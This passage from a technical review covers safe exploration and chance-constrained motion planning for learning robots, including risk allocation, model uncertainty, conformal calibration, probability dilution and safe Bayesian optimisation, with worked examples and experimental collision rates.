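Mustafa and colleagues tested their parallel planners with limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The robot followed the least cautious plan with an assessed risk below 0.05, and braked if no plan met that threshold. The table shows their hardest test, 100 simulated drives among 10 pedestrians who sometimes changed direction.

| Planner | Highest assessed risk | Average duration | Drives with a temporary freeze | Drives with a collision |
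|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 0.05 | 0.023 | 18.3 s | 13% | 1% |
| Limit 0.1 | 0.072 | 17.8 s | 12% | 6% |
| Limit 0.2 | 0.140 | 15.9 s | 8% | 8% |
| All three in parallel | 0.045 | 16.1 s | 6% | 2% |

The combined planner was nearly as fast as the least cautious one and froze less often than any of the others. It used the plan with the 0.2 limit 81% of the time, which shows that a plan's nominal limit can be a poor guide to its actual risk. The difference between one and two collisions in 100 drives is too small to be meaningful, so the test does not show whether the extra speed made the driving less safe.

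Mustafa and colleagues assess risk as the highest probability of collision with any one pedestrian at any one step, not the risk of a whole plan or drive. A plan with a risk of 0.045 at each of its 20 steps would pass, although its total risk could be much higher. The method brings the risk per step closer to its limit, but the risk per episode still has to be measured separately.

More recent work tries to make the original plan less cautious. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) choose the risk shares and how strongly the robot will correct its errors while it is moving. Both affect the margin k(ε)·σ. A larger share of risk reduces k, while stronger corrections can reduce σ but require more motor effort. The test by Ono and colleagues suggests that planning for corrections is worthwhile, since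 doing so gave a path with a lower objective value in all 100 trials.

Optimising both together is difficult because the margin multiplies one choice by the other, which makes the problem non-convex. Earlier methods alternated between the two, with no guarantee of reaching even a local optimum. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg instead prepare a list of correction rules in advance and let the planner pick one. They also replace the Gaussian multiplier with a close approximation that standard solvers can handle.

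### Dividing risk between the robot and its surroundings

A planner can divide its risk by cause as well as by time. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (Dawson, Jasour and colleagues, 2023) separates uncertainty about obstacle positions from *tracking error*, the robot's deviation from its planned path. The paper uses Δ for the total risk limit and δ for only the part that comes from the environment.

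To account for uncertainty about obstacles, the planner enlarges each one until the enlarged shape contains the real obstacle with probability 1 − ε. If the robot stays outside that shape, its risk of hitting the obstacle is at most ε. For each obstacle at each step, the planner finds the smallest ε for which the robot is still outside the enlarged shape. The sum of these values over all steps and obstacles must be at most δ.

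Tracking error can move the robot onto a more dangerous path, where this total is higher. The planner therefore also requires that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the path the robot actually follows still has a total of at most δ. The overall probability of collision is then at most:

1 − (1 − γ)(1 − δ) = γ + δ − γδ ≤ γ + δ

Keeping γ + δ ≤ Δ is enough to meet the risk limit. With Δ = 0.05, the planner might allocate 0.03 to risk from the environment and 0.02 to risk from tracking error. It sets this split while optimising the path.

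In a simulated parking task with a risk limit of Δ = 0.2, the path planned by Dawson and colleagues' method had a collision risk of 15.5%. The risk was 22.8% for a planner that accounted only for the environment and 93% for one that accounted only for tracking error. Another planner accounted for both but estimated the risk from very few sample points. Its path collided in 59.1% of simulations, although its estimated risk was within the limit. Dawson and colleagues also checked for collisions between the planned steps. Their method uses a linear approximation for the tracking error, so it does not strictly guarantee the limit either.

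In a second task, a mobile robot arm had to pass two obstacles with Δ = 0.05. Accounting for tracking error reduced the collision risk from 5.1% to 0.7% and raised the path cost by 12%. The risk is again far below the limit, as expected from a method that adds risks over steps, obstacles and causes.

### Safety at all times

All the limits so far cover a fixed number of steps. Koller and colleagues use a stronger definition, under which a robot is *δ-safe* if:

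Pr(x_t ∈ F for every t = 1, 2, 3, …) ≥ 1 − δ

This definition also requires the commands to stay within the robot's physical limits. The probability covers the robot's entire operation, so δ = 0.05 means a 95% chance of no violation at all, whether the robot runs for 1,000 episodes or a million.

A robot that faces the same independent risk of failure at every step will eventually fail, however small that risk is. Keeping the total risk within δ over endless episodes requires giving each episode a smaller share than the last, such as half of δ for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. If δ is 0.05, the twentieth episode's share is only about 0.00000005.

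Koller and colleagues keep risk from adding up over steps by assuming that the robot's motion has no randomness. The only unknown is a fixed error in the dynamics model, and they assume that with probability at least 1 − δ this error stays within known bounds wherever the planner relies on them. If it does, a planner that allows for every error within the bounds never breaks a constraint. The chance of ever breaking one is therefore at most δ, however many steps the robot takes. The guarantee doesn't cover random disturbances such as wind or a slipping wheel, which would add new risk at every step. It also requires a backup controller that can keep the robot safe when it starts from any state in a known set.

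If the bounds are wrong, the robot may fail in many episodes for the same reason, so failures can come in clusters. In the most extreme case, the robot has a 5% chance of failing in all 1,000 episodes and a 95% chance of never failing. The average is 50 failures, the same as with an independent 5% risk in each episode. An owner who stops training after the first crash would much prefer the clustered risk.

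The guarantee depends on how wide the bounds are. In their experiments, Koller and colleagues set the bounds at two of the model's standard deviations, because the width the theory requires can be too cautious. The experiments therefore test the planning method, but the proof no longer guarantees the probability of 1 − δ.

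## Learned models, and why the true risk can differ from the stated one

The σ in a learning robot's safety margin is an estimate, so a chance constraint limits only the estimated risk. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) makes this explicit for a robot that relies on a model to predict how other road users will move.

### Noise and ignorance

*Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data the robot collects, such as gusts of wind. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that data can remove, such as not knowing how slippery a floor is. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that the two call for different responses. Epistemic uncertainty can justify gathering information or restricting where the robot operates, while aleatory uncertainty may require a more robust controller even after the robot has collected more data.

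Suppose a robot brakes in front of a wall. It overshoots its predicted stopping point by a fixed amount, not yet known, plus noise that changes from stop to stop. The engineer models both as Gaussian, with standard deviations of 20 cm for the fixed part and 5 cm for the noise. The variances add, so σ = √(20² + 5²) = 20.6 cm, and the Gaussian margin at ε = 0.05 is 34 cm.

That 5% is an average over all the robots the engineer considers possible, but the real robot has one fixed error. If it overshoots by 10 cm, it will almost never touch the wall, whereas at 40 cm it will hit the wall in 89% of stops. The observed collision rate can therefore be far from ε even when the engineer's distribution reasonably summarized what anyone knew.

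Ignoring the uncertainty is usually worse. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) simulates a robot arm inserting an object into a partly filled slot whose exact position is unknown. Its planner accounts for many possible positions and limits the CVaR of the safety violation across them. At its most cautious setting, the planner succeeded in 82% of trials with no contact violations, compared with 50% for a chance-constrained planner that used a single best estimate. The two planners also used different risk measures, so the gap does not come only from how they handled uncertainty about the slot's position.

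### How a model produces σ

A *Gaussian process* predicts an unknown function from measurements, using a *kernel* κ(x, x′) that specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. After n measurements, the variance that remains at input x is:

σ_n²(x) = κ(x, x) − κ_n(x)ᵀ(K_n + s²I)⁻¹κ_n(x)

The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the amount by which the measurements reduce it. The vector κ_n(x) contains the kernel values between x and each measured input, the matrix K_n contains those between each pair of measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the noise variance.

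For the braking robot, let x be the speed at which it starts to brake. Suppose the fixed errors have a correlation of 0.61 at speeds 1 m/s apart and 0.14 at speeds 2 m/s apart. One test stop from 1 m/s reduces the variance of the fixed error at that speed to 400 − 400²/(400 + 25) = 23.5 cm², so its standard deviation falls from 20 cm to 4.9 cm. Adding back the noise variance of 25 cm² gives a total σ of 7.0 cm. The table shows the margins, all at ε = 0.05.

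| Test stops from 1 m/s | Margin at 1 m/s | Margin at 2 m/s | Margin at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 cm | 34 cm | 34 cm |
| 1 | 11 cm | 28 cm | 34 cm |
| 10 | 9 cm | 27 cm | 34 cm |

The noise keeps the margin at 1 m/s above 8 cm no matter how many times the robot repeats the test. At 3 m/s, the margin still depends almost entirely on the engineer's initial guess of 20 cm. The formula for σ includes the speeds of the test stops but not the measured distances, so if every test had overshot by 80 cm, four times the assumed standard deviation, σ would be the same unless someone changed the kernel.

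An *ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task. In the common probabilistic version, each network predicts both a mean and a noise variance. The total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the means, which measures how much the networks disagree. If five networks predict overshoots of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cm, each with 5 cm of noise, then σ = √(25 + 2) = 5.2 cm. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulated prediction only while the uncertainty due to ignorance stays below a threshold, because learned models are typically unreliable outside their training data. However, networks trained only on dry floors may all make the same mistake on a wet one, and their agreement would then make σ too small.

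Some regression methods are designed for inputs that differ from the training data. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) considers a drone that can learn to land fast only by landing a little faster each time. The physics stays the same, but the speeds move away from those in the training data, which is called *covariate shift*. The method trains its model against a hypothetical adversary that picks the worst outcomes consistent with statistics from the data. The adversary has more freedom where the planned motion moves away from the training data, so σ grows there. In simulations of a drone landing and of a pendulum in wind, the method did better than conventional approaches and needed much less tuning.

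Nakka and colleagues used this kind of regression for the thruster robot, partly because Gaussian processes work poorly in many dimensions and need careful kernel tuning. The robot often collided in the first round, which suggests that designing a model for shifted data does not make its early predictions reliable.

### When σ is too small

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong in the places that matter. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, simulated a robot whose dynamics model was correct on normal floor but not on slippery patches, where the robot moved 1.3 times as far as the model predicted. At each step, the model gave a region meant to contain the robot's next state 90% of the time. The region contained the next state 90% of the time on normal floor, but only 6.4% of the time on slippery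 patches. If 1 step in 100 were on a slippery patch, the overall figure would still be 89%, so an engineer who checked only the average would see almost nothing wrong.

Exploration makes this problem worse because the robot deliberately goes where it has little data. There, σ depends mostly on the choice of kernel or on how the networks happen to extrapolate, and there are few measurements to check it against. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) adds that if a model is poorly calibrated, following its uncertainty doesn't provably guide exploration either. The robot may then take risks to collect data it doesn't need.

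At ε = 0.05, the Gaussian margin is 1.645σ. If the model's σ is half the true value, this margin keeps the robot only 0.82 true standard deviations from the wall, and a Gaussian error exceeds that 20.5% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for lower risk levels and for the distribution-free margin.

| Specified ε | Actual risk with the Gaussian margin, Gaussian errors | Worst-case risk with the distribution-free margin |
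|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 3.9% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 0.4% |

If the estimated σ is half the true value, the worst-case risk under the distribution-free margin rises by a factor of less than four at any ε. Under the Gaussian margin, the risk is 4 times the specified level at ε = 0.05 and 61 times at ε = 0.001. An engineer who uses the Gaussian margin therefore needs a much more accurate σ when specifying a very low risk level, but data on the large errors that matter at that level are the scarcest.

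### What the guarantees assume

Proofs of safety during learning deal with this problem by assuming that σ is good enough. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call a model well calibrated if the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all states, actions and episodes at once:

|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ c_n·σ_n(x)

Here x is a state and action together, f is the true dynamics, μ_n is the model's prediction, and c_n is a *confidence factor* that widens the interval. For Gaussian processes, a widely used result sets:

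c_n = B + s·√(2(g_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

In this formula, s bounds the size of the noise and g_n is the most information that the earlier measurements could have provided. B is an upper bound on the complexity of the unknown function, measured by its *norm* in a space of functions defined by the kernel. The norm increases as the function gets larger or varies more rapidly. The engineer has to supply B before the first trial.

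The robot's prior knowledge must also include a safe starting policy. Vignola and colleagues require at least one policy whose expected cost stays below the limit by some margin under every dynamics model that B allows. The starting model can come from recorded data or a simulator, and B must then cover the difference between that model and the real robot.

The starting policy also restricts what the robot can learn. Vignola and colleagues prove only that their method finds a nearly optimal policy among those the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. A legged robot that can walk safely might never learn to run with this kind of method if it falls at the speeds in between, even if it could run safely.

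Many methods add a fallback controller. At each step, Wendl and colleagues' method adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then switches to the fallback. The fallback takes over when the total reaches a budget. This limits the expected cost, not the probability of a collision. The fallback must be safe under every plausible model. If B is too small, those models may not include one that matches the real robot, and then the guarantees for the starting policy and the fallback no longer hold.

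### Safe Bayesian optimisation and its confidence factors

*Bayesian optimisation* tunes a controller in few trials. A Gaussian process predicts how well each setting will perform, and the algorithm uses these predictions to choose the next setting to try on the robot. The safe version may try only settings whose performance is above a threshold h. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe. It adds others when the lower end of the model's confidence interval and a limit on how fast performance can change together imply that they are above h. It then tries the setting with the most uncertain performance among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

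Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical confidence factor with a rule of thumb. Their examples include Koller and colleagues, who used two standard deviations in the experiments described earlier. Published robot experiments used fixed values of 2, 3 or 4. The theoretical factors were often too large for the algorithm to explore, but setting the value by hand voids the guarantee.

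To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each. With a factor of 2, the true function fell outside its confidence interval somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, though the number varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, using δ = 0.01 in the runs where the factor came from theory.

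| Confidence factor | Runs with at least one unsafe trial, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated from the correct norm | 0 |
| Calculated from a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The theoretical factor is never smaller than the norm, so here it was at least 10, five times the hand-set value. The 29% failure rate comes from one artificial function and is weak evidence of how often robots fail. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that the rules of thumb have worked in real experiments. But they object that the method is meant for systems where a single failure is unacceptable, so users can't find a good factor by trial and error.

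A better formula only partly fixes the problem. In the last row of the table, an engineer who underestimates the norm still gets 13 times the permitted number of failures. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive a reliable bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large bound instead can make the confidence intervals so wide that the algorithm stops exploring.

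Their own algorithm, LoSBO, does not use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. After measuring a performance y at one setting, it accepts another setting at distance d if:

y − E − L·d ≥ h

E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the fastest rate at which performance can change. With y = 1.0, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0.5, the algorithm may move up to 0.2 away from the measured setting. If E and L are correct, no trial is unsafe, and the engineer can tune the confidence factor freely because it now affects only exploration.

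L is also hard to know, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out. Fiedler and colleagues reply that L is a maximum rate of change and so has a physical meaning, which means an engineer can sometimes get it from physics or a detailed simulator. That is an advantage, but performance can change very abruptly near the edge of stability. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its error by a constant at each step. The error slowly disappears if the constant is 0.9999 but grows without limit if it is 1.0001.

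Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and picks a value near the top of the range of their norms. In a test on 200 artificial functions, it underestimated the true norm twice. They also used it to tune the balancing controller of a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, and all 30 iterations were safe. At the settings they used, their theorem guarantees only about an 89% probability that an entire run is safe, so one safe run is weak evidence. The theorem also assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. The researchers concede that nobody can check this assumption.

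Noise can also break the guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shows that standard algorithms can choose unsafe settings when the noise occasionally produces very large errors. The method it proposes stayed safe in the same test and safely tuned a controller for a Franka robot arm. But all its experiments assumed a norm of 1, so even the arm test relied on a quantity that Fiedler and colleagues say engineers cannot determine.

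### Calibrating σ with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which can set a margin directly from past errors, can also correct a model's σ, and it needs no bound on the norm. For the braking robot, it works as follows:

1. Fit the dynamics model and stop changing it.
2. Make 199 new stops. For each one, record how much closer to the wall the robot stopped than predicted, divided by the predicted σ. This is the *score*.
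3. Sort the scores and take the 190th smallest, because 0.95 × 200 = 190. Call it q.
4. Use q·σ as the margin for the next stop.

If the next stop is like the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds q is at most 10/200, or 5%, whatever the distribution of the errors. With Gaussian errors and a correct σ, q will be close to 1.6. If σ is half its true value, q will be close to 3.3, which doubles the margin and corrects for the underestimate.

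The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 stops the robot might have made, and an unlucky set gives a margin that is too small. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule that also limits the probability of an unlucky set. With 199 stops and a 5% limit on each probability, such a rule uses roughly the 195th score instead of the 190th.

A single q also applies the same correction in easy and difficult conditions. In the slippery-floor simulation, one correction for the whole map raised coverage on the slippery patches from 6.4% to between 62% and 72%, still short of the intended 90%. On normal floor, the regions then covered 100% of outcomes and were 40 to 53 times as large as necessary.

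Marques and Berenson therefore calculate a separate q for each type of situation. Their method sorts situations by the robot's velocity, its command and the camera view ahead, and groups those with similar errors. On maps that had contributed no calibration data, coverage rose to 91–94% on the slippery patches and stayed near 91% on normal floor. This is the most convincing recent calibration result, but the method needed about 176,000 to 242,000 recorded movements, including many on slippery floor. A real robot would have to collect these safely first. The guarantee also covers only one step ahead.

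### When the policy changes

Conformal prediction assumes that the old and new data are *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the combined data is equally likely. Learning breaks this assumption. If the robot calibrates its model while driving slowly and then learns to drive fast, the model's new errors come from different conditions. Even changing the margin can break the assumption, because the robot then takes different paths. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* accounts for this kind of shift when it updates the margins of robots that move around each other.

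One response is to enlarge q in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does this by assuming a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one. Suppose the change can alter the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points. Calibrating for a 2% error rate, by using the 196th of the 199 scores, then guarantees an error rate of at most 5%. If the change could be 5 points or more, no finite margin would guarantee this.

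Another approach gives more weight to the old data that resemble the new conditions. If the new policy drives fast five times as often as the old one, each fast stop counts five times. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that these methods are little used in practice because the weights are hard to calculate when the state has many dimensions. And if the old policy never drove fast, the data contain no fast stops to reweight. The paper's own method also starts from a policy already known to be safe.

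Adaptive methods, such as one by Gibbs and Candès (2021), widen the prediction interval after each miss and narrow it slightly after each correct prediction. With a target miss rate of 5%, a miss changes the setting that controls the width 19 times as much as a correct prediction does, so the changes balance when 1 prediction in 20 is a miss. The long-run miss rate stays close to the target even if conditions keep changing, but the interval widens only after the robot has made errors. The robot can make some of these errors in open space, where they do no damage, but they may be a poor guide to errors near obstacles. A drone close to a wall, for example, is subject to air currents that don't affect it elsewhere.

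### When more uncertainty makes a plan look safer

A σ that is too small is dangerous, but for some planners a very large σ is also dangerous because it lowers the calculated probability of collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) studies this effect, called *probability dilution*, in satellites that pass close to each other.

Suppose a robot and an obstacle are both round, with a combined radius R, and the best estimate is that their centres will coincide. If the uncertainty is Gaussian and equal in both directions, the calculated probability of collision is:

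P = 1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²))

With R = 0.5 m, this gives:

| σ | Calculated probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | almost 100% |
| 0.5 m | 39% |
| 1 m | 12% |
| 2 m | 3% |
| 5 m | 0.5% |

Once σ exceeds about 1.6 m, a planner with a 5% limit would let the robot drive straight at the obstacle's most likely position. The probability is spread so widely that less than 5% of it lies within the half-metre that counts as a collision.

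Satellite operators face this regularly, because their position errors are often hundreds of metres and the satellites only a few metres across. When σ is ten times the combined radius, the calculated probability of a miss is always at least 99.5%, even if the satellites are about to collide. Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. Balch and colleagues examined a threshold used at NASA, a collision probability of 0.00044, which can never trigger an alarm for two objects with a combined radius of 5 m while σ is above about 170 m.

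The calculation would be right if σ described real randomness. If a satellite on a collision course fires a faulty thruster in a random direction, it will probably avoid the collision, and a stronger push makes it safer. Poor tracking data also increase σ, but they don't move the satellite. The low probability may still be correct as an average, because most encounters with such vague estimates end in a miss. But a planner that compares plans by this number will count ignorance as safety, and may choose a path past a poorly located obstacle over one past an obstacle it has measured well.

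Dilution can affect a robot planner that calculates the probability of hitting an object of limited size, if σ is large compared with that object. It can also affect planners that count collisions in simulated outcomes, because the simulated obstacles scatter so widely that few land on the path. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) calculates a collision probability of 14.82% for a robot and an obstacle that are touching, each with a radius of 5 cm. With almost exact position estimates, the figure would be close to 50%. The paper's planner penalises any action with a probability above 1%, so it would still avoid this one, but a large enough σ would bring the probability of the same contact below that limit.

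The margin k(ε)·σ does not have this problem, because it always grows with σ. Planners that replace a round obstacle with a flat wall also avoid it, because the region behind the wall extends without limit and probability cannot spread past it.

Balch and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the regions of uncertainty around satellites from overlapping. Dawson and colleagues achieve the same effect by enlarging an obstacle until it contains the true position with probability 1 − ε. With σ = 2 m and ε = 0.05, the robot's centre would have to stay 5.4 m from the obstacle's estimated centre, which is impossible in a small room.

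## Planning exploratory motion under a chance constraint

An exploring robot has the most to learn where its model's uncertainty σ is large, but a large σ also widens the safety margin and can rule the motion out. Planners usually reward information in the objective and limit risk in the constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrated the effect on a small grid map, with an explorer that earned a bonus for visiting unknown squares. The largest bonuses lay to the east, and the explorer went there at a looser safety setting but not at the strictest one. In another test, it first rejected a diagonal step as unsafe, then accepted the same step after seeing more of the map.

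### How Info-SNOC plans a path

Nakka and colleagues named the planner for their thruster robot Info-SNOC, short for information-cost stochastic nonlinear optimal control. It works in rounds:

1. Fit the friction model to all the data so far. For any speed and command, the model predicts a mean and a variance for the unknown force.
2. Plan a 40-second path that saves fuel and satisfies the chance constraint at every moment.
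3. Starting from that path, plan another one that also counts information, under the same constraint.
4. Draw one specific path at random from the range of motions that the information-gathering plan predicts.
5. Fly the drawn path with a feedback controller, which corrects deviations along the way.
6. Add the new measurements to the data and start again.

Apart from a penalty for missing the goal, the planner minimises this cost, added up over the path:

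(1 − ρ)·effort − ρ·(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_n)

Effort is the size of the thruster commands, and each σ_i is the model's standard deviation for one component of the unknown force. The number ρ is the *exploration weight*. At ρ = 0 the planner only saves fuel, and at ρ = 1 it only looks for states where the model is uncertain.

Suppose one path has a total effort of 10 and a total uncertainty of 2, while another has an effort of 16 and an uncertainty of 6. Their costs are equal at an exploration weight of ρ = 0.6, and above that the planner picks the second, more informative path. If someone multiplies the uncertainties by 100, for instance by converting metres to centimetres, the planner switches paths at about ρ = 0.015. The effect of a given weight therefore depends on how the uncertainties are scaled, so engineers can't carry a good value over from one robot to another.

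The planner repeatedly replaces the problem with a simpler convex one near the current path and solves that instead. The information term can make this process numerically unstable, so the planner computes the fuel-saving path first to have a reasonable starting point. This helped in practice, although Nakka and colleagues can't guarantee that the process converges.

### Collisions over fifteen rounds

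The exploration weight appears only in the objective function, so the fuel-saving and information-gathering paths were planned with the same risk level of 0.05 at each moment. The table shows the number of collisions in 1,000 trials per round without a safety filter, in the layout with a wall and one large obstacle.

| Planner | Collisions in the first round | Collisions after 15 rounds | Change |
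|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 699 | 563 | −19% |
| Chance-constrained, saves fuel (ρ = 0) | 51 | 38 | −25% |
| Chance-constrained, seeks information (ρ = 1) | 227 | 107 | −53% |

Seeking information led to 4.5 times as many collisions in the first round and 2.8 times as many at the end. Nakka and colleagues attribute the collisions to model error and saturated thrusters. Both are likely to be worse on the information-gathering path, because it is chosen to reach unfamiliar states and its higher thrust may leave less in reserve for corrections.

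Another possible explanation is that a chance constraint sets only an upper limit on risk, and the most efficient path past this particular obstacle may have been well within it. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, so the four- to fivefold increase in collisions cannot be treated as a general effect of exploration. It does show that the same ε can produce very different collision rates, depending on the planner's objective. The researchers tested ρ only at 0 and 1 and kept ε at 0.05 throughout, so their results do not show how collisions change with the risk level.

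The fall from 227 to 107 is far too large to be chance, but the fall from 51 to 38 could be. With 1,000 trials each, two identical planners would differ by 13 or more about one time in six. The information-gathering runs supplied the data for both paths, so the collisions in those runs led to little measurable improvement in safety during the robot's ordinary work. The runs did improve the model, whose prediction variance fell from 0.01 to 0.003, and the fuel-saving path came to use less fuel.

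Collisions during learning also matter to the robot's owner. Suppose a robot without a filter makes one information-gathering run per round, and its collision rate stays between the first and last values in the table. Its chance of completing all 15 rounds without a collision is then between 2% and 18%, compared with 46% to 56% for fuel-saving runs. Nakka and colleagues therefore add a barrier-function filter to correct the commands in real time.

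### A fixed unknown is not noise

Some of the trouble may arise because Info-SNOC's planner treats the robot's friction, which is unknown but fixed, as random noise that takes a new, independent value at every instant. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) object in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* that this ignores how a fixed error keeps pushing the robot the same way. *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (2021), from the same group, traces the mistake to the step that replaces the unknown parameter with Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jitter.

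Treating a constant drift as a series of independent errors can greatly understate the uncertainty in a robot's position. Suppose a robot drifts sideways at an unknown constant speed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm/s. After 40 seconds, its position has a standard deviation of 40 cm. A planner that assumes a new independent drift each second calculates a standard deviation of only √40 = 6.3 cm, because independent errors partly cancel. Even the distribution-free margin at ε = 0.05 would then be only 28 cm, and if the drift is Gaussian, the robot would exceed that margin in about 25% of runs.

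It is unclear how many of the thruster robot's collisions have this cause. Its feedback controller resisted drift, and its model predicted a very large variance for the end of the path, so σ was not obviously too small there. The criticism matters more for the proofs, which assume a different kind of uncertainty from the real robot's.

### Exploring until the goal is within reach

Lew and colleagues assume that the unknown parameters stay constant. In their example, a free-flying robot must carry a payload of unknown mass past obstacles on a space station. Before the job, they train a neural network on simulated robots with different payloads. During the job, the robot adjusts only the network's last layer, which multiplies a list of learned features by a list of weights θ. This keeps the mathematics simple enough to calculate a *confidence region*, a set that contains the true weights at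 all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

The robot then looks for a path to the goal that is safe for every θ in the confidence region and every disturbance within known bounds. If there is one, the robot follows it. Otherwise it plans an exploratory loop that is also safe for every such θ and ends in the region where the robot started, where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. Among loops of different lengths, it chooses the one with the largest expected information gain. It updates θ with the data from that loop and tries again to plan a path to the goal.

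As in the proof by Koller and colleagues, δ applies to the whole job, because every loop and the final trip are safe if the confidence region contains the true weights. If an obstacle blocks the only route, the robot keeps exploring near its starting region and never attempts the trip.

The proof assumes that the network can represent the real dynamics and that the spread of weights after training is wide enough. Engineers can check both assumptions on simulated robots held back from training, but a real robot may differ from all of them. The planner also can't calculate exactly where the robot might end up, so it simulates a few thousand combinations of weights and disturbances. It then encloses the results in a region, which can miss an extreme outcome.

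Lew and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot of about 16 kg, which floated on air bearings over a granite table. Planned forces were at most 0.4 N along each axis. At 0.1 m/s, such a robot needs 4 seconds and 20 cm to stop, so a late correction does little good. In the run they analyse, δ was 0.1. The robot first made a short loop with almost no thrust, which revealed the slight tilt of the table. Two loops with larger forces then measured its mass and balance, and it reached the goal without breaking a constraint. With a planner that used only the average model, the robot hit obstacles, even with feedback. In other runs the robot failed to reach the goal, for instance because its gas tanks were too empty, and stayed in its starting region. These individual runs don't provide a collision rate.

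### What happens when the risk level changes

Lew and colleagues varied the risk level in simulation. They ran 250 trials at each setting, using four obstacle layouts and payloads that brought the robot's total mass to between 25 and 60 kg. A run failed if the robot collided with something, broke another constraint or missed the goal, or if the planner found no solution. The number of exploratory loops measures how much exploration delays the delivery.

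| Noise | Allowed risk δ, per run | Runs with a collision | Failed runs | Exploratory loops, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 2.4% | 6.8% | 2.3 |
| Low | 0.2 | 4.4% | 6.4% | 2.4 |
| Low | 0.5 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 2.2 |
| High | 0.1 | 7.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| High | 0.2 | 8.4% | 10.4% | 2.3 |
| High | 0.5 | 12.4% | 17.2% | 2.0 |

Raising the allowed risk δ from 0.1 to 0.5 did not change the failure rate at low noise. At high noise, it saved 0.4 of a loop per run, but the robot collided 12 more times in 250 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. At δ = 0.5, the failure rate was far below the limit. At δ = 0.1 and high noise, it was exactly at the 10% limit, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 14%, so the test can't confirm the guarantee at that setting.

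The response is weak partly because the size of the confidence region depends on δ only through a logarithm and a quantile of the chi-squared distribution. For this robot, with six state variables and 32 learned features for each, changing δ from 0.1 to 0.5 shrinks the region's radius by at most about 10% before learning begins. The planner therefore works with nearly the same set of possible robots and makes nearly the same plans. Lew and colleagues suspect that most failures at low noise came from extreme outcomes that the simulated samples had missed, which δ does not control.

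Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing δ. The researchers replaced the trained features with generic random ones, adjusted the initial uncertainty to fit, and left δ at 0.1. Collisions rose to 16% at both noise levels, while the failure rate was 40% at low noise and 46% at high noise. The generic features could not represent the robot's motion well enough, so the confidence region did not contain an accurate model. With the trained features but no allowance for uncertainty about the payload, the robot immediately moved toward the goal and collided in 60% of runs at low noise and 41% at high noise.

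Lowering the planner's risk level, δ, therefore can't be relied on to reduce collisions proportionally. Between 0.1 and 0.5, δ had only a weak effect on collisions, and a better model would have reduced them more. The table gives little evidence about much lower levels, such as 0.001.

### Keeping a way back

The exploratory loops above return to safety only at the end, but Koller and colleagues require the robot to have a way back to safety at every step. Their method, SafeMPC, is a form of *model predictive control*, in which the robot plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first command and then plans again.

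At each step, SafeMPC searches for a short sequence of commands that ends in a known safe region and stays within the limits for every motion that is plausible under the model. If it finds one, the robot carries out the first command. If it finds none at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the previous sequence back to the safe region, where a backup controller takes over. If the proof's assumptions hold, the robot is δ-safe throughout its operation.

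The length of the return path affects how much the robot can learn. Koller and colleagues had a simulated pendulum explore while staying close enough to upright to recover. When it had to get back in one step, it could barely leave the safe region, and learning soon levelled off. A four-step return gave the best results. With five steps, the predicted uncertainty at the end of the return path was so large that the planner was too conservative, at least until the model improved.

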